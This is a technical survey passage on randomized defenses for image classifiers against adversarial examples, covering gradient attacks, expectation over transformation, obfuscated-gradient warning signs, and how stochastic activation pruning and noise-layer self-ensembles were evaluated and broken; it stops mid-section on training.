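# Stochastic activations and injected weight noise as defenses against adversarial examples

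## Randomized networks and the averaged-gradient attack

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class. Around 2013, researchers noticed that they could make an accurate classifier fail by altering a picture so little that a person sees no difference. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples, and many proposed defenses followed. One family of defenses makes the network random. It switches off a random part of the network's internal signals, adds noise to them, or draws new weights for every prediction, so that an attacker cannot know exactly which network will process the picture. The papers introducing these defenses often reported large gains in robustness, but part or all of the gain disappeared when attackers learned to average over the noise. Judging what remained requires knowing the standard attacks and the attack built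 for random networks.

### Attacks within a budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and whose distance from the original $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The usual distance for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight levels. The $\ell_2$ norm instead measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on images that a named attack has altered within a named budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy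 under the strongest attack within that budget, because the attack used may be weak.

Most attacks follow the gradient. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. A backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which holds for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget in one step:

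$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to explain why a method as crude as FGSM works. If the model has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, FGSM changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ but moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels. Even a 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 values to change. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

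Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one projects the picture back into the permitted region $x + \mathcal{S}$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from $10^5$ random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

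Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner approached the problem from the other end in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack fixes no budget and looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big).$$

Here $Z$ holds the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. The penalty $g$ reaches zero once $t$ has the top score. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the attack weighs success against keeping the change small. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works. This search becomes unreliable against a random network,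 because a change that succeeds on one pass may fail on the next.

Adversarial training is the defense that any other has to beat. It trains the network on adversarial examples generated as training goes along, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

with an attack such as PGD standing in for the inner maximum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy with a budget of 8 levels per pixel value. Under attack the same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Those are 2017 figures, but the method has kept its place: *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) still describes adversarial training as a state-of-the-art defense, and one that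 puts all of its extra cost into training and none into prediction.

Training with random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. As a control on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues added $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random to each pixel of the training images. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained network. Random noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so it almost never resembles the worst-case perturbation. Randomized defenses instead keep the noise on while the network makes predictions.

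### Where the noise enters

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer multiplies the activations of the layer below, a list of numbers $h$, by a weight matrix $W$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$. Noise can enter this computation at four points.

| Point of entry | What the layer computes | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped activations | $\phi(W(m \odot h))$ | which entries of $h$ the mask $m$ sets to zero (the mask scales up the rest to compensate) |
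| Noise added to activations | $\phi(W(h + n))$ | one random number for every activation |
| Noise added to weights | $\phi((W + \eta)h)$ | one random number for every weight |
| Weights from a learned distribution | $\phi(Wh)$ with $W \sim q$ | the weights themselves; training fits $q$ instead of a single $W$ |

The last two rows are similar. Adding Gaussian noise to a weight is the same as drawing that weight from a Gaussian centered on its stored value, so the two methods differ in how training sets the spread. Activation noise and weight noise differ more, because weight noise is multiplied by the activations before it reaches the next layer. Its size there depends on the input, unlike that of fixed-size activation noise, so an attacker who changes the input also changes the noise.

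A noise draw, written $\omega$, is one sample of all the random quantities in a single pass, and $f(x, \omega)$ is the vector of class probabilities that results. With single-draw prediction the defender runs the network once and takes the top class, and the same picture submitted twice can come back with two labels. With averaged prediction the defender runs it $m$ times and takes the top class of

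$$\hat F_m(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x, \omega_j).$$

Averaging multiplies the computation for each prediction by $m$. The required $m$ depends on how close the highest class scores are. For diffusion purification, a related defense that adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with a generative model before classification, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that 50 repetitions suffice when the correct class scores well above every other class. As $m$ grows, $\hat F_m$ converges to the expected output $F(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega f(x, \omega)$, which is deterministic. This makes predictions more stable for the user, but it also gives the attacker a more stable target, which a defender may not want.

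### What the attacker knows

A robustness claim means little without a specified attacker. Randomized defenses are mostly judged against a white-box attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this attacker as knowing the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defense, including the noise distribution, but not the random values drawn at test time. Such an attacker can run a private copy of the network and study its behavior under as many noise samples as they like. A query-only attacker can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot compute gradients.

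A randomized defense can fairly keep its random draw secret, just as cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace such a secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Noise drawn afresh for each prediction meets both conditions. A single random vector, chosen once and added to every output, fails the second because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

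Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject any artificial limit on an attacker's computing time. They count two networks as equally robust if they are equally easy to fool, even if an attack takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other. By this standard, noise that only forces the attacker to do more computation does not make a network more robust, although an evaluation that stopped the attack too early may well have shown an improvement.

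Randomness makes it less clear when an attack has succeeded. If the network predicts from a single random draw, an altered picture might fool it on 70% of draws, and robust accuracy measured with one draw per picture can vary between evaluations. If the defender averages predictions over many draws, the natural test is whether the averaged prediction is wrong. For some random defenses, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also used a much stricter criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the network erred ten times out of ten, so that one lucky draw was not enough.

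### Averaging the gradient

An attacker who takes one backward pass through a random network gets the gradient of the particular network that the draw happened to produce. By the next step that network is gone. What the attacker wants is a change that raises the loss on average over all the networks the defense might produce, so the quantity to maximize is the expected loss

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[L(f(x,\omega), y)\big] = \int p(\omega)\, L(f(x,\omega), y)\, d\omega.$$

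An expectation is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If the weights $p(\omega)$ do not themselves depend on $x$, the gradient moves inside:

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \int p(\omega)\, \nabla_x L(f(x,\omega), y)\, d\omega = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x,\omega), y)\big].$$

So the gradient of the expected loss is the expected gradient, and anyone can estimate an expectation by sampling. The attacker draws $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_k$, runs one backward pass for each, and uses the mean:

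$$\hat g_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(x,\omega_i), y).$$

PGD then proceeds as before, but it uses the sign of $\hat g_k$ instead of the sign of a single gradient and takes fresh draws at every step. This is the averaged-gradient attack, also called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Not every defense meets the condition on $p(\omega)$. If a network drops activations with probabilities that depend on their magnitude, then changing the image changes the probabilities, and the exact gradient contains an extra term that plain averaging omits. Omitting this term does not always matter much in practice. Stochastic activation pruning drops activations this way, yet averaging the gradient over ten draws was enough to break it.

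The averaged-gradient attack gets its name, expectation over transformation, from work on physical objects. Adversarial images tended to stop working once someone printed them and photographed them from a new angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by optimizing over a distribution of rotations, scalings, lighting changes and camera noise, with new samples at each gradient step. Its best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle, which a standard classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and a turtle in two. An attacker faces the same problem with a random network as with a random viewpoint, and the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients applied the method to random networks.

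Against a defender who averages predictions, the attacker can average at a different place. *Stochastic Security* (2020) computes the mean output over several draws first and then takes the gradient of the loss at that mean, which it calls the natural attack on an averaged defense. The two versions differ in how they weigh the draws. Suppose the defender averages probabilities, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and $p_i$ is that probability on draw $i$. Then

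$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x(-\log p_i).$$

Draws on which the network still favors the correct class get more weight than draws on which it is already fooled. This weighting makes sense when the network predicts only from the average over draws, but an attacker has less reason to prefer it when the network predicts from a single draw.

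With enough noise samples, either version of the attack follows the gradient of a fixed function, much as it would in an ordinary network. Any remaining robustness then comes from the averaged function itself, which may be smoother or otherwise harder to fool than the noiseless network, rather than from randomness obscuring the gradient.

### How many draws are enough

Suppose the expected gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and the gradient from any one draw is normally distributed around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $k$ draws leaves the mean at 0.1 and shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the estimate has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

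| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of the right sign | Progress compared with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The last column is the chance of a right move minus the chance of a wrong one. This difference is the average rise in loss from a small sign step, as a fraction of the rise from the same step taken with the exact gradient.

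A single noise draw is a poor guide to which way to move one pixel value, but small advantages add up across the thousands of values in an image, which is also why FGSM works. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image behaved like this one and independently of each other, a single draw would move about 1,658 of them the right way, well above the 1,536 expected by chance. These assumptions don't hold exactly for real gradients, because one noise draw affects many pixels at once and some pixels matter much more than others.

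The computation the attack needs depends on the ratio of noise to signal in the gradient, not on the number of possible noise patterns. Defenders have sometimes argued that a huge number of random configurations makes the attack infeasible. Carlini and colleagues warn against this argument because an example that fools the network on a moderate number of random choices often fools it on the rest.

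PGD averages out some of the noise even with one draw per step. Each step uses fresh noise, so over many steps the wrong moves partly cancel while the right ones accumulate. If the pixel value above takes 40 steps with one draw each, and its expected gradient stays constant, it follows a random walk with a slight drift and ends up displaced in the right direction about 69% of the time. Averaging the same 40 backward passes into one step would get the direction right about 74% of the time. With ten draws at each of the 40 steps, the value ends up displaced in the right direction about 95% of the time.

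The cancellation is only partial, for reasons the toy example leaves out. Taking the sign discards the size of each noisy gradient, so strong and weak signals count equally. The gradient also changes as the attack alters the image, so gradients from early steps become outdated, and the projection removes any movement past the edge of the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner observed that slightly wrong gradients, averaged over many iterations, can still produce adversarial examples, but they were discussing attacks that replace a non-differentiable component with an approximation, not attacks on noisy networks.

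Averaging over the noise has strengthened attacks in some experiments but not in others. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), a defense paper, found the averaged-gradient attack no stronger than standard PGD against its own random network, and took this as a sign that the ordinary gradients were reliable. They may be, but the result would be the same if the noise were large and PGD averaged it out over its steps. Comparing the two attacks at a small number of steps would help show which explanation is right. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an attack optimized over many noisy passes drove accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, while an attack that allowed for only a single noise injection left it at about 40% or higher. An evaluation without averaging can therefore miss the entire weakness.

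A 40-step attack with 10 draws per step needs 400 backward passes per image, compared with 40 for plain PGD. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 4 million passes, and each random restart adds another 4 million. Evaluations of ordinary networks often run 1,000 steps or more, which would require at least 10,000 passes per image with 10 draws per step.

These sums probably explain some of the draw counts that researchers choose. *DRIFT* (2025) tests its defense with 40 steps and 5 draws per step, or 200 passes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that its attack was much more effective with 5 draws than with 1, but that 10 added little and took far longer because the extra passes did not fit in memory together. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compares defenses including activation pruning, dropout and Gaussian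 noise using 10 draws, after a pilot showed no significant gain beyond that. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used up to 40 against a defense that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image.

A plateau at 5 or 10 draws is decent evidence that this number is enough for the defense tested, but much weaker evidence that it is enough for a noisier one. In the toy example, doubling the draws from 10 to 20 raises the chance of a correct sign only from 62% to 67%. A tester who stopped there because the change was small would still be far from the exact gradient. Later theoretical work addresses how the number of draws should grow with the noise.

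### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

A gradient attack can fail because the network has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or because such examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the second case obfuscated gradients when the defense's design causes it. They distinguish three sources: gradients that are missing or wrong because some operation has no usable derivative, gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations, and gradients that depend on test-time randomness. Noise defenses belong to the third type by construction, but that alone does not make them worthless. Of nine defenses at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

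The same paper lists five symptoms that should make a reader suspicious of a reported robust accuracy.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack is strictly stronger than a single step, so if FGSM beats PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do.
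3. Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success. With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn any picture into a different one, so every classifier should drop to 0%.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. The suggested check is brute force, with $10^5$ or more random points inside the budget.
5. A larger budget does not bring more success. Each increase only adds options for the attacker.

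The second symptom is the least reliable one for noise defenses. Gradient-free attacks compare the network's outputs on slightly different images, and noise corrupts that comparison. Carlini and colleagues identify randomized models as the most common class on which existing gradient-free attacks fail. So when a gradient attack beats a gradient-free one on a randomized network, the result is only partly reassuring, because the gradient attack may be good or the noise may have weakened the gradient-free one.

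*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a randomized defense with 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It reports 76.63% accuracy under a set of gradient attacks adapted to random models and 81.81% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The paper interprets the lower accuracy under gradient attacks as what one would expect if the gradients are informative. Accuracy also falls steadily as PGD gets stronger, reaching 76.10% with 100 steps, 5 restarts and 5 draws per step. The PGD result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how well a gradient-free attack handles noise. Increasing the number of draws would test the effect of randomness more directly than increasing the number of steps.

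For randomized defenses, Carlini and colleagues also advise freezing the randomness at one value and attacking the resulting network. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty, and the tester should repair it before drawing conclusions about the noise. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate falls.

Passing every check is still only weak evidence that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues say that completely ineffective defenses probably exist that satisfy their whole checklist, which is much longer. Comparing a defense with adversarial training alone is often more informative, especially when the defense includes adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found an example outside the noise family. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, had a reported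 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. Their attack cut that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

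## Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off some of a network's activations on every pass, keeping large activations more often than small ones. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* as an addition to already trained networks. They reported that SAP raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one attack from 31.0% to 76.7%. In the same year, Athalye and colleagues published an attack that reduced SAP's accuracy to 0%. Their implementation of SAP contained a flaw, but a corrected attack published in 2020 had almost the same result.

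### How the pruning works

Suppose a layer has just computed the activations $h_1, \dots, h_a$. SAP does four things before passing them on.

1. It gives each activation a selection probability proportional to its size, $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$.
2. It draws $r$ times from this distribution with replacement, so it can pick the same activation more than once.
3. It sets every activation that it never picked to zero.
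4. It divides each survivor by the probability that the activation had of surviving.

One draw misses activation $j$ with probability $1-p_j$, and all $r$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p_j)^r$. The keep probability and the output are therefore

$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r, \qquad M(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j/q_j & \text{if the draws picked } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Take a layer with activations (4, 2, 1, 1) and $r = 4$. The activations sum to 8.

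| Activation | Selection probability | Keep probability | Value if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.93 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 2.42 |

If the four draws pick the first activation three times and the second once, the layer outputs (4.27, 2.93, 0, 0). On average, the layer keeps 2.4 of the four activations.

The division in the last step preserves each activation's expected value, since activation $j$ becomes $h_j/q_j$ with probability $q_j$ and zero otherwise. In a purely linear network, the expected output would therefore equal the output without pruning. Real networks are not linear, so the match is only approximate, but it is why Dhillon and colleagues expected a trained network to tolerate the pruning. Ordinary dropout keeps every activation with the same probability regardless of its size, which does more damage to a network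 that was not trained with it.

The number of draws sets the strength of the defense. Dhillon and colleagues express it as a percentage of the number of activations in the layer, so SAP-100 draws as many times as there are activations, as in the example above. With many more draws, nearly every activation is kept and the network behaves almost like the original, while with far fewer, clean accuracy falls. Dhillon and colleagues got their best results at about 100% and used SAP-100 for their main experiments.

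### The case for a random defender

The motivation comes from game theory. Dhillon and colleagues describe classification under attack as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a distribution $\pi$ over pruned versions of the network and the attacker chooses a distribution $\rho$ over permitted changes to the image:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi,\ \delta\sim\rho}\big[L(M_m(\theta),\, x+\delta,\, y)\big].$$

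Here $M_m(\theta)$ is the network with pruning pattern $m$. In games of this kind the best strategy is usually random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. This supports randomizing the defense but gives little guidance on how to do it. SAP fixes $\pi$ by hand, and nobody solved the minimization to see whether pruning by activation size is close to optimal.

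The attacker in this game knows $\pi$ and is therefore white-box. Dhillon and colleagues derived the averaged-gradient form of FGSM as this attacker's best single step.

SAP's main practical attraction was that it could be added to the activation layers of an existing network without retraining.

### The reported gains

Dhillon and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a fairly small image classifier, to 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and added SAP after every ReLU, the function that replaces negative activations with zero. They averaged the defended network's output over several forward passes. Perturbation budgets are in pixel levels out of 256, so a budget of 4 is about 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale.

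Their main test used FGSM, the single-step attack, with the gradient averaged over 100 noise draws. Against perturbations of 1, 2 and 4 levels, SAP raised accuracy by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 percentage points over the undefended network. It lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on unaltered images and by 5.2 points against perturbations of 16 levels.

A second test used an iterative attack that changes each pixel by one level per step and takes as many steps as the budget has levels. Against SAP, the attack averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at each step. Dhillon and colleagues also generated adversarial examples on the undefended network, where the gradient has no noise, and tested the defended network on them.

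| Budget (pixel levels) | Undefended network | SAP-100, attack through its own gradients | SAP-100, attack through the undefended network's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

Going by the third column, SAP had nearly solved the problem at these budgets, since the defended network's accuracy under attack was only 6.6 points below its clean accuracy.

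They also reported a gain from adding SAP to adversarial training. They trained another ResNet-20 on a mixture of 80% unaltered images and 20% adversarial ones with a budget of 2 levels. It reached 75.0% accuracy on clean images and 67.5% at a budget of 4. Adding SAP lowered clean accuracy to 74.1% and changed little at small budgets, but it raised accuracy by 7.8 points at 16 levels and 7.9 at 32. These budgets are two and four times the usual limit of 8 levels. A gain that appears only at such large budgets is hard to interpret, especially when the attack on the defended network has to use a noisy gradient.

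The remaining experiments applied SAP to agents trained to play six Atari games. Without an attack, SAP lowered the score in every game, from a 4.5% drop in Bowling to a 65.8% drop in BattleZone. Under a one-level attack on the screen image, the agent with SAP outscored the one without it in five of the six games, by 10.4% in Assault and 3,425.9% in Bowling. The Bowling figure is so large mostly because the undefended agent scored very little under attack.

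Dhillon and colleagues also tried dropout and several kinds of Gaussian noise on weights and activations, but found no comparable benefit and left open why only SAP worked.

### Warning signs in the same results

The last column of the table should have raised doubts. An attacker with the weights can compute an ordinary gradient without the pruning and submit the resulting image to the defended network. At a budget of 4 levels, this lowered SAP's accuracy by 32.5 points from its clean level, about five times as much as the attack built specifically for SAP. These experiments therefore supported a robust accuracy of at most 50.8% at 4 levels, not 76.7%.

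Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to the attack on SAP, which needs more computation and is noisier than an attack on an ordinary network. That explanation is probably right, but it undermines the headline result. If the attack failed because its gradients were too noisy, then the 76.7% reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

The single-step results suggest the same thing. Undefended accuracy under FGSM was 66.3% at one level and 56.4% at two, and adding the reported gains gives 78.5% and 72.7% for SAP. Under the iterative attack, SAP's accuracy was 82.0% and 80.2%. The single-step attack therefore lowered accuracy more than the iterative one, which is the first symptom of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. This happened because the single-step attack averaged 100 draws and the iterative attack only 10.

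With a budget of one level, both attacks take one step of the same size, so the comparison isolates the effect of the draws. The step lowered SAP's accuracy by 1.3 points with 10 draws, 4.8 points with 100 draws, and 8.1 points with the undefended network's noise-free gradient. Ten draws were far too few against this defense, and even 100 gave a weaker attack than ignoring the noise.

Dhillon and colleagues also tried 1,000 draws in the single-step attack. Accuracy fell further, but SAP still beat the undefended network at budgets of 1 and 2 levels. Computing time helps explain why they did not combine many draws with many steps. One backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs. At that speed, an attack on all 10,000 test images with 100 steps and 10 draws per step would take about four and a half days.

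The iterative attack was weak even without the noise. It took at most four steps at the budgets in the table, and an undefended network kept 31.0% accuracy at a budget of 4 levels. Athalye and colleagues found that thermometer encoding without adversarial training kept only 1% accuracy under a full-strength attack at almost the same budget, which was no measurable improvement over a standard model. Results from the weaker attack therefore show little about how robust a defended network is.

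### The 2018 attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with PGD, averaging the gradient over 10 draws at each step and fixing a numerical problem in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the example in all ten trials, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

The budget of 0.015 is close to the 4 levels at which Dhillon and colleagues reported 76.7%, so the two results for the same defense seem to differ by 68 points. Athalye and colleagues used a wide ResNet with about 95% clean accuracy before pruning, while Dhillon and colleagues used a ResNet-20 with 89.8%. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because neither network was adversarially trained.

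Their account of what went wrong in the original evaluation is less convincing. They write that Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP only with a single gradient step, and that a gradient from one sample of the randomness is ineffective. But the published paper includes an iterative test, and its attacks on SAP average over 10, 100 or 1,000 draws. Averaging alone therefore cannot explain why one attack failed and the other worked, since both averaged over 10 draws per step. The remaining differences are the number of steps (between 100 and 10,000 across their attacks, according to Athalye and colleagues), the repair of the numerical fault, and the copy of SAP that they attacked.

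### Dividing by almost zero

Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradients explode because the backward pass divides by numbers very close to zero. The example layer shows how this happens.

If the layer (4, 2, 1, 1) gains a fifth activation of 0.001 and $r$ is still 4, that activation's selection probability is 0.001/8.001, or about 0.000125, and its keep probability is about 0.0005. If it survives, SAP divides it by 0.0005, which increases it two-thousandfold to about 2, half the size of the largest activation in the original layer.

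The forward pass copes with this. The backward pass needs the derivative of $h/q(h)$, where the keep probability $q$ itself depends on $h$:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\frac{h}{q(h)} \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \;-\; \frac{h\,q'(h)}{q^2} \;\approx\; 2{,}000.6 - 2{,}000.0 \;\approx\; 0.6.$$

The true gradient is below 1, but backpropagation obtains it by subtracting two terms of about 2,000 each. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. Rounding $1-p$ to that precision can put an error of up to 0.024% into $q$, which is 0.48 on a term of 2,000 and not far below the gradient itself. For an activation of 0.00001, the two terms are about 200,000 and the error can reach several thousand. If the activation is below roughly 0.0000002, $1-p$ rounds to exactly 1, the keep probability becomes zero and the division fails. ReLU layers routinely produce exact zeros, so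 code that computes the scale factor for every activation often runs into this case unless it has a safeguard.

An activation of 0.001 survives only once in 2,000 passes, but a layer of an image classifier has thousands of activations, so a few tiny ones survive in most passes. One exploding term is enough to swamp the useful part of the gradient for every pixel that feeds into it. Averaging over draws does not help much, because one enormous gradient makes the mean of ten enormous.

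Even with the arithmetic repaired, simply averaging the derivative over passes omits a term when an activation's size affects its chance of survival. The activation of 0.001 survives one pass in 2,000. Its derivative is 0.6 on that pass and zero on the others, so the average is about 0.0003. However, its expected output is exactly $h$, whose derivative is 1. The table repeats the calculation for the other activations.

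| Activation | Derivative of its expected output | What averaging over fixed patterns converges to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0003 |

Averaging over more draws brings the attacker closer to the values in the last column, which are wrong, so the attack makes almost no use of small activations. An attacker could instead treat the scale factor as a constant during the backward pass. This gives the correct average gradient of 1, but the gradient for the smallest activation is 2,000 on one pass in 2,000 and zero on the rest, so ten draws would almost always return only zeros.

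The undefended network does not have either problem. It passes every activation on unchanged, so the derivative at the pruning step is 1, with no noise. Because SAP rescales the surviving activations to preserve the mean, the unpruned network approximates the average of the pruned ones well. This argument covers the average output of a single layer, and later nonlinear layers complicate it, but it fits the finding that adversarial examples made on the undefended network reduce SAP's accuracy more than examples made on SAP itself.

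### The corrected attack

Athalye and colleagues had to write their own version of SAP, which was not among the defenses they listed as having complete source code, although the published SAP paper links to sample code. They released their re-implementations and attacks. In slides for a talk on the work, Carlini (2018) asked whether the team had got everything right, answered "It's possible we didn't", and pointed the audience to the public code. He also wrote that the team had reproduced the original claims under the original, weaker attacks and had shown its results to the researchers who proposed the defenses.

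Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 attack was evaluated on a flawed re-implementation of SAP, which made the defense weaker than it should have been. The attack was not effective against SAP as originally specified.

Dhillon and Carlini still cut the accuracy of correctly implemented SAP to 0.1%, at a perturbation budget of 0.031, by replacing the gradient with one from the undefended network. Their attack is a version of a technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for components without a usable derivative, in which the attacker replaces the component with a simple approximation during the backward pass. For SAP, the natural approximation is to leave out the pruning.

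The erratum is also a reply from the defense's side, since Dhillon was the first author of the SAP paper. He and Carlini agree that the published attack was flawed and that the defense does not work. Their successful attack takes an approach the SAP paper had already tried, in which examples made on the undefended network brought SAP down to 50.8% with a budget of 4 levels. The later attack had twice that budget and probably used many more than four steps.

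In an independent test reported in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, a network with SAP at a single layer withstood 29.40% of PGD attacks on average, compared with 29.18% for the same network with no defense.

The 2018 attack did not address the reported gain from adding SAP to adversarial training, because Athalye and colleagues gave results for SAP alone. The corrected attack also works easily here, since an attacker can drop the pruning and use gradients computed on the adversarially trained network. Unless pruning affects the average prediction in a way the argument above misses, accuracy should end up close to that of adversarial training alone. The extra 7.8 and 7.9 points at 16 and 32 levels came from an attack that had to estimate its gradients through the pruning, the same weakness that had inflated the results for SAP alone.

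## Random self-ensembles with noise layers

Stochastic activation pruning is applied after ordinary training, so an attacker can drop the pruning and use the plain network's gradients. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) used noise during training as well as prediction. Their defense, random self-ensemble, adds Gaussian noise before every convolution and averages the predictions over many draws. On CIFAR-10 it kept 86% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack that reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 9%. Later tests with PGD gave much lower figures. The defense does improve robustness somewhat, but mostly against small $\ell_2$ changes.

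### The noise layers

A noise layer adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each activation. For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues used VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, with $\sigma = 0.2$ on the input image and $\sigma = 0.1$ before every later convolution. (An earlier version of the paper lists 0.4 for the input.) On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, 0.2 is 51 of the 256 levels, more than six times the usual $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8.

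Liu and colleagues used noise layers to save memory. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was already known to help against attacks, but every network has to be stored. They give the example of AlexNet, an older image classifier that takes 240 MB, so a hundred copies would take 24 GB. With noise layers, each random draw yields a slightly different network from a single set of weights. They averaged over 50 draws in their main tests and found that clean accuracy stops improving at about 10.

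Training minimizes the expected loss over the noise,

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[L(f(x_i,\omega), y_i)\big],$$

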